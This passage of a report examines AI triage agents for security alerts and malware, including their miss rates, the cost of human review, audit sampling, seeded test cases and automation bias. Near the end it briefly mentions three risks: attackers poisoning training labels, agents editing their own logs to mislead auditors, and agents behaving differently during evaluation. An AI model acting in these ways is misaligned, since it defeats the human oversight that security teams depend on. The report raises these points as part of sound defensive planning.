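The Judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack. It can dismiss one only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing the case. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The software missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts to analysts, 18.4% of the total, and only 12 of those were false alarms. Of the alerts it dismissed, 99.3% were benign.

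The test behind these impressive figures was probably easier than a real queue. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest, missing only five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. All but five of the attack alerts also came from two kinds of website scanning. AIDA missed four of those five, including one of the two in which the attacker gained extra privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, so the test is least useful to a SOC for judging how AIDA handles attacks other than those two kinds of scanning.

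The Adversary and Judge don't seem to explain the low miss rate either. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly changing a proposed escalation to a dismissal. This saved analysts some work but prevented no misses. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the whole system. The low miss rate probably came from how the Strategist gathered evidence and treated empty searches.

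In a second recorded attack of a different kind, AIDA missed 1 of 20 attack alerts. That is encouraging, but the true miss rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

### The argument for automatic closure

Some security teams already let software close cases. Microsoft sells a triage agent, the one used in the phishing trial, that resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. In March 2026, Microsoft began extending the agent to some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, including a few about malware running in the cloud. This wider version is still in preview.

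The main argument for letting software close cases is that most are harmless. Microsoft says that in most organisations, more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms. Microsoft (2026) reports that the agent saves analysts at one American hospital network over 200 hours a month. Closing harmless cases also makes attacks a larger share of those that remain, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. And it prevents reviewers from changing correct benign verdicts into false alarms.

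Bono also argues that analysts tend to agree with benign verdicts anyway. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a product announcement, makes a stronger claim, that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". Bono's figure was for malicious emails found per minute of an analyst's time, not the total number found.

In Bono's own results, when the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 54% of the analysts who saw that verdict overruled it. If the agent wrongly judged one attack in five harmless, as it did in the trial, analysts who reviewed every email would find about 81% of attacks. Letting software close the emails it judged harmless would lower this to 70%. Whether those 11 percentage points justify the work depends on how much review time it takes to find each additional attack.

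### The cost of each recovered miss

The average time needed to recover one miss is:

time per case ÷ (share of benign verdicts that are wrong × share of those that reviewers catch)

In the trial, 1 in 20 benign verdicts was wrong. Bono reports an average review time of 50.5 seconds per email, so reviewing 20 benign verdicts takes about 17 minutes. Analysts catch 54% of the missed attacks, so they spend about 31 minutes reviewing emails for each one they catch.

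The true figure is probably about twice that, because the trial's timings seem to be mislabelled, as explained earlier. If each harmless email takes 1.8 minutes, which is more likely, each recovered attack takes 67 minutes. Either amount of time is well worth spending if the attack would have given someone control of an employee's account.

The review time needed to catch each miss rises quickly as the software improves. The last column is based on a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each malware file and catches 80% of the misses.

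| Benign verdicts that are wrong | Email at 50.5 seconds | Email at 1.8 minutes | Malware file at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 31 minutes | 67 minutes | 6 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 2.6 hours | 5.6 hours | 31 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 hours | 56 hours | 313 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 260 hours | 556 hours | 3,125 hours |

The table is based on the assumption that reviewers catch the same share of misses at every error rate. They would probably catch a smaller share as misses became rarer, so the lower rows may be too optimistic.

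At real alert volumes, checking the software's dismissals can take an unreasonable amount of analysts' time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of them from true attacks. At 24,000 alerts, two or three a day would be real. If AIDA kept its error rates from the first test, it would send analysts about 280 false alarms a day and miss one real alert every two weeks. Only about 1 in 320,000 dismissals would be wrong. If analysts spent 1.8 minutes on each dismissal and had a 54% chance of catching a mistake, they would need nearly 18,000 hours to recover one missed alert.

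Nobody should review all those dismissals, but a high share of correct dismissals is weak evidence that the software can spot real threats. In this SOC, software that dismissed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time.

Review also introduces errors. Analysts in the phishing trial wrongly flagged 14% of the emails that the agent had correctly called harmless. They raised about five false alarms for every missed attack they caught when 1 in 20 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts was wrong, and would raise about 260 if only 1 in 1,000 were wrong.

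The formula for the deferral band with an imperfect reviewer combines these costs. Its lower edge is the point at which reviewing a benign verdict starts to be worthwhile. At the invented costs of 1,000 for a miss, 100 for a false alarm and 5 for a review:

- Reviewers as accurate as the analysts in the phishing trial are worth their cost if more than about 1 in 29 benign verdicts are wrong.
- Reviewers who miss 20% of malware and wrongly flag 10% of benign files are worth it above about 1 in 54.
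- Perfect reviewers are worth it above 1 in 200.

Better reviewers therefore make automatic closure harder to justify, as does a higher cost for a miss. If a miss cost 10,000, the first threshold would fall from 1 in 29 to about 1 in 285.

### When closure is defensible

Closing benign verdicts unseen is defensible when a team can meet these conditions:

- **The team has measured the error rate on its own cases.** People have independently judged a recent set of cases from the same queue, and the upper end of the confidence interval for wrong benign verdicts is below the team's threshold. A vendor's average or a test on easier files isn't enough.
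- **The error rate is low for each important kind of case.** A good average can hide a type of attack that the agent always misses, as AIDA's results on rarer attack stages suggest.
- **The agent has evidence that the case is harmless.** A search that returned nothing or a program that quit the sandbox after one second should lead to an "uncertain" verdict, which goes to a person.
- **Some cases always go to people.** These include files on critical servers and cases with a high risk score, however confident the agent is. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, use a similar safeguard for alerts. Several agents carry out different checks, and a reason for escalation from any one of them keeps the alert open.
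- **The team can find and undo a mistake.** It keeps the evidence, scans closed files again as detectors improve and reopens a case when new information arrives. A random sample of closed cases still goes to analysts.

Malicious files can contain material designed to mislead the agent, so the team's test set should include such files.

A closed case should also carry a label such as "closed by software" rather than just "benign", so that the agent's mistakes don't enter the training data as confirmed harmless files.

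Project Ire's 2025 results fail the first condition by a wide margin, since about half of its benign verdicts on the difficult files were wrong. AIDA's 0.7% rate of wrong dismissals would meet the first condition if reviewers performed like those in the phishing trial, but not if they were perfect. Its results on the rarer attack stages would fail the second condition. A team could reasonably start by letting software close cases for a narrow group of files, such as unmodified copies of the team's own installers, and add other kinds as the team collects evidence on each.

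Teams that can't meet these conditions can rank cases instead of closing them. Defender gives groups of related alerts a priority score from 0 to 100, and Microsoft says those with low scores stay visible in the queue. If analysts never reach the bottom of the queue, an attack there goes unnoticed, just as it would in a closed case. But the team can count the unopened cases, and analysts can still review them when they have time.

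## Checking that human review works

A team's ordinary records don't show how much malware its reviewers miss, but five checks can supply parts of the answer.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of cleared files | The share of cleared files that are malicious | Rare misses, unless the sample runs to thousands of files |
| Seeded cases with known answers | How often analysts miss the kinds of malware in the test | Misses on malware that nobody has identified yet |
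| Independent second review | How consistent analysts are | Mistakes that both analysts make |
| Overrides, split by whether they were right | Whether analysts overrule the right verdicts | Wrong verdicts that analysts accepted, unless the team checks those too |
| Queue age | How long cases wait | Whether the verdicts are correct |

The accounts of working checks below come from companies that triage SOC alerts, and the figures on how a verdict influences reviewers are for phishing emails. The calculations apply them to the malware files in the staffing example.

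### Auditing cleared files

In that example, Gemini 3.1 Pro clears about 9,300 files a day, and about 23 of them (0.24%) are malicious. Suppose an auditor examines 300 of the cleared files, chosen at random. The probability that the sample contains no malware is:

(1 − 0.0024)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49

About half of such audits would therefore find nothing, even if the auditor never made a mistake.

A clean audit of n files supports an upper limit on the miss rate p. The limit is the highest miss rate at which a sample of n files would still come up clean 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

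If a sample of 300 files contains no malware, the team can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 1%, which would still allow up to 93 missed files a day. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 files, all of them benign, and 750 hours of review at 15 minutes per file. Even if the true rate were 0.05%, a sample of that size would contain some malware 78% of the time. With one malicious file in a sample of n files, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 4,700 files to reach 0.1%.

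The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can lead to poor decisions later. At the invented costs of 1,000 for a miss and 5 for a review, clearing a file costs 10 on average if the miss rate is 1%, so the team would decide to review every cleared file. At the true rate of 0.24%, clearing a file costs 2.4, which is less than a review. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information. For example, if an earlier audit of 3,000 similar files found seven malicious ones, the combined estimate is 7 in 3,300, or 0.21%.

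A team can find more misses for the same effort by sampling risky files more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the cleared files were packed, and 10 of the 23 malicious files were among them. Sampling 150 packed files and 150 others would find 1.7 malicious files on average, compared with 0.7 in a plain random sample of 300. To estimate the overall miss rate, the team must count each malicious file found in the packed group as about 7 files and each one found in the other group as about 55.

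### How SOCs sample their work

Companies often describe their audits as a percentage. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that the company's analysts check a random 5% of alerts. PwC, which sells an AI agent that reviews every ticket, puts the usual sample at about 10%. But the precision of an audit depends on how many cases are checked. Five percent of 9,300 files is 465, and if the audit finds no errors in them, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.65%. Five percent of 500 alerts is only 25, and the same result gives an upper bound of about 11%.

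*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) reports that the security company Expel checks 20 of its roughly 500 daily alerts. Expel draws them at random from both day and night work and takes the sample size from ISO 2859-1, an industrial standard for inspecting batches of goods. Inspectors use a check sheet that focuses on whether the analyst followed the right process. Twenty cases can reveal a step that analysts often skip, but at a miss rate of 0.24%, 95% of 20-file samples would contain no missed malware. Pooling the daily samples would give 3,000 files in 150 days, but the resulting bound on the miss rate would describe the average over that period, so a detector that began to fail last week would hardly affect it.

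Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes a similar system at the Swiss company InfoGuard, which samples AI-written analyses every week and picks critical cases more often. Reviewers sort errors into three classes so that minor procedural faults don't obscure a missed attack. The SOC inspects more cases when batches fail and fewer when quality stays high. This is reasonable for common errors, but a run of good results is weak evidence about rare ones. At the rate above, ten consecutive 20-file samples would contain no missed malware 62% of the time. A team should relax its checks only when it has examined enough files in total to put a low enough upper bound on the rate of missed malware.

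### Hiding the verdict from auditors

A malicious file in the sample is useful only if the auditor recognises it. If auditors missed malware as often as the analysts in Bono's phishing trial missed attacks, the audit would shrink accordingly:

| Auditors | 300 files are worth | Files needed for a 0.1% bound | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 300 | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| Miss 17% (no verdict shown) | 249 | 3,600 | 900 hours |
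| Miss 46% (wrong verdict shown) | 162 | 5,600 | 1,400 hours |

Even with the verdict hidden, auditors who receive a batch made up entirely of cleared files know that the machine called every one benign. The team should mix cleared, deferred and flagged files in random order in one audit queue, and also hide the machine's score and explanation and any earlier analyst's verdict.

Audits also produce false alarms. Among 3,000 cleared files, about seven are malicious. Auditors who miss 20% of malware and wrongly flag 10% of benign files would flag about six of the malicious files and 300 benign ones. Counting every flagged file as a miss would put the miss rate at 10%, so a specialist has to examine each one in depth before the team counts it.

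### Seeding the queue with known cases

Because random audits turn up so few malicious files, they reveal little about the reviewers themselves. A team can measure reviewers directly by placing *seeded cases*, files with known answers, in the ordinary queue. If m is the expected miss rate and e the acceptable margin of error, the number of malicious files needed for a 95% confidence interval is roughly:

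1.96² × m × (1 − m) ÷ e²

To estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 60 malicious files. To estimate it to within five points, it needs about 250. These totals give one rate for the whole team, and measuring each of ten analysts to within ten points would take about 600 files.

Seeding faster gives an answer sooner but makes malware more common in the queue than it normally is. The example queue has about 12 malicious files among 243. Adding three a day raises the malicious share from 5% to 6% and produces a team estimate in 20 working days. Adding 30 a day would measure every analyst in the same time, but malware would make up over 15% of the queue. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so this test could overstate how well analysts normally perform. The team could keep the share at 5% by adding 19 benign files for each malicious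 one, but even at three malicious seeds a day, that would add 15 hours of review daily.

The seeds must also resemble real work. A well-known virus detected by 60 antivirus engines mainly tests whether analysts can read the engines' results. Better seeds are files that the detector deferred or wrongly cleared, and that specialists later identified as malicious or benign. The analyst should see the evidence that was available when the file first arrived, including the old antivirus results, but none of the team's own reports. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) gives the same advice for AI agents, which may otherwise reuse the conclusions of earlier reports.

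Even good seeds include only malware that somebody has recognised, so they probably understate the miss rate on new families.

Seeds can also measure automation bias. The software can show a wrong benign verdict on a random half of the malicious seeds and no verdict on the rest. Sixty files in each half would be enough to detect a gap in miss rates as large as the gap in the phishing trial. Detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 20% would take about 290 files in each half. Analysts should know that the queue contains seeds, but not which files they are. The software must intercept their answers on seeds so that it doesn't release a seeded file or train on the result.

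### Independent second review

In a second review, another analyst judges the same file without seeing either the machine's verdict or the first analyst's. A specialist then settles any disagreements. The overall agreement rate is nearly useless when most files are benign, because two analysts who each flagged 5% of files at random would agree on 90.5% of them. The agreement rate among files that at least one analyst flagged is more informative.

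The overlap between two reviewers can also give an estimate of what both missed. If one finds A malicious files, the other finds B and they have C in common, then:

estimated total = A × B ÷ C

Suppose specialists confirm 40 of the first analyst's finds and 35 of the second's, with 28 in common. The estimated total is 50. Together the analysts found 47, so there are probably about three that neither found.

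This works only if the analysts' mistakes are independent, but in the malware-sorting game, most experts misjudged the same few programs. If the true total were still 50 but the analysts had 32 finds in common because the same files were easy for both, the formula would give 44. The analysts would have found 43 files and would appear to have missed one, when they had missed seven. A second review therefore more often gives a minimum for the number of missed files than a good estimate of it.

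### Overrides and queue age

Once specialists have established the correct verdicts, a team can sort its overrides into right and wrong. In this invented example, analysts reviewed 240 files and overrode the detector on 20.

| | Detector was right | Detector was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepted the verdict | 210 | 10 |
| Analyst overrode the verdict | 5 | 15 |

The analysts caught only 15 of the detector's 25 errors, although three-quarters of their overrides were correct. To learn about the ten they missed, the team has to check a random sample of accepted verdicts as well as the overrides. It should also count changes from benign to malicious separately from changes from malicious to benign.

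*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper with no experiment, suggests that analysts record a short reason for each override. A reason such as "attack already blocked" would help a team separate disagreements about the response from disagreements about whether the activity was malicious.

Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* recommends tracking closed alerts that later turn out to belong to real incidents. This count is a minimum for the number of mistakes, and it can rise because investigators have become better at finding old ones.

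The team should measure how long cases still in the queue have been waiting, as well as how long completed cases waited. If analysts always open the newest file first, the average wait for completed cases can be ten minutes while a file from three weeks ago remains unopened. If waits get shorter while analysts miss more seeded cases, they are probably rushing.

### When verdicts become training labels

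Teams often retrain a detector on their analysts' decisions. If the analysts saw the detector's verdict first, they will have accepted some of its errors, and the detector is then trained on those errors as if the analysts had confirmed them independently.

Suppose the detector gives a tentative benign verdict on 100 deferred files from a new malware family, and analysts miss 46% of them, as in the phishing trial. The team's records then contain 46 malicious files labeled "benign, confirmed by analyst". Measured against those labels, the detector appears to have made 54 mistakes instead of 100. If it is then trained on those labels, its confidence scores may rise enough for it to clear similar files without deferring them, so no analyst will be able to correct the error.

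*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* warns that attackers could exploit this loop by staging harmless-looking outcomes to influence the labels. For example, an attacker might submit harmless versions of an unusual program until analysts routinely clear it, then add the malicious part. Ndichu and colleagues note that the field still lacks an auditable way to feed analysts' decisions back into detection without creating such blind spots.

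One remedy is to have analysts permanently review some cases blind. If the software hides its verdict on a random 5% of deferred files, analysts review about 12 files blind a day, which takes three hours. In 20 working days this produces about 240 labels that the detector didn't influence. Only about 12 of those files would be malicious, so the team still needs seeded cases to measure misses. The team should also include some cleared and flagged files in the blind reviews, because it can't find errors in the detector's firm verdicts from deferred files alone.

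Specialists should settle every case where the blind verdict differs from the machine's, plus a few random cases where the two match, since both can be wrong. The team can then use the blind labels to test the detector and keep the ordinary ones for training, recording who judged each file and whether they had seen the machine's verdict. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* also recommends that people approve each retraining and that the team test each new model on a fixed set of known cases before installing it.

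### Warning signs

Routine measurements can show that something has changed, but each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Sign | Possible problem | Other explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts agree with nearly every verdict | They accept verdicts without checking | The detector is nearly always right | Seed files on which its verdict is wrong |
| Reviews take only seconds | Analysts skip the evidence | Many files are variants of one they know | Compare misses on seeded cases in fast and slow reviews |
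| Overrides vary by shift | Tired analysts or different standards | Different files arrive at night | Give both shifts some of the same files |
| The backlog grows | Too few analysts, or slower ones | An outbreak or concept drift makes the detector defer more | Track arrivals, minutes per case and staffed hours separately |
| Overrides suddenly increase | An update or missing data has made the verdicts worse | New analysts apply a different standard | Have specialists rejudge a random sample of overrides blind |

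Small differences in override rates are often due to chance. If two shifts each review 60 files and both override 8% of verdicts on average, either could easily record one to nine overrides on a given day. A manager who responds to every such gap may teach analysts to aim for a normal-looking number.

### Guidance for analysts and organisations

Zeltser's guidance is the most specific to malware. Lenny Zeltser created REMnux, a widely used malware analysis toolkit, and his September 2026 cheat sheet covers analysts who direct AI agents. Whether the agent or the analyst leads the work, the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Zeltser recommends describing a sample to the agent in neutral terms, because the agent may adopt a verdict that the wording implies, and confirming each important claim by a second method. Several of his points would work well on an auditor's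 check sheet:

- Did a tool fail or time out, and did the agent report this as finding nothing?
- Did a suspicious address or name come from the sample, or from the analysis tool's own help text?
- Did the agent treat packing or anti-debugging code as proof of malice, although legitimate programs use both?
- When one claim turned out to be false, did the agent recheck the conclusions that depended on it?

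Zeltser is an experienced practitioner but gives no figures for how many errors this advice prevents. A team could measure the effect by giving the check sheet to half its analysts and comparing how many seeded cases each half misses.

Official guidance is more general. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers AI agents of every kind. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. It recommends human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and says that people, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. In malware triage, such actions could include deleting a file from thousands of computers.

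The agencies also recommend audits that combine human review with automated analysis of logs. They advise against letting agents write to those logs, because an agent that could edit its own record could mislead the auditors. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which is another reason to make seeded cases look like ordinary files. But ASD's ACSC doesn't explain how to measure the accuracy of the human reviewers.

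*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US standards agency NIST (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), recommends human review of AI incident classifications and early escalation of the wrong ones to analysts. Following that advice requires a way to find the wrong classifications, including those of cases the AI system never marked as serious.
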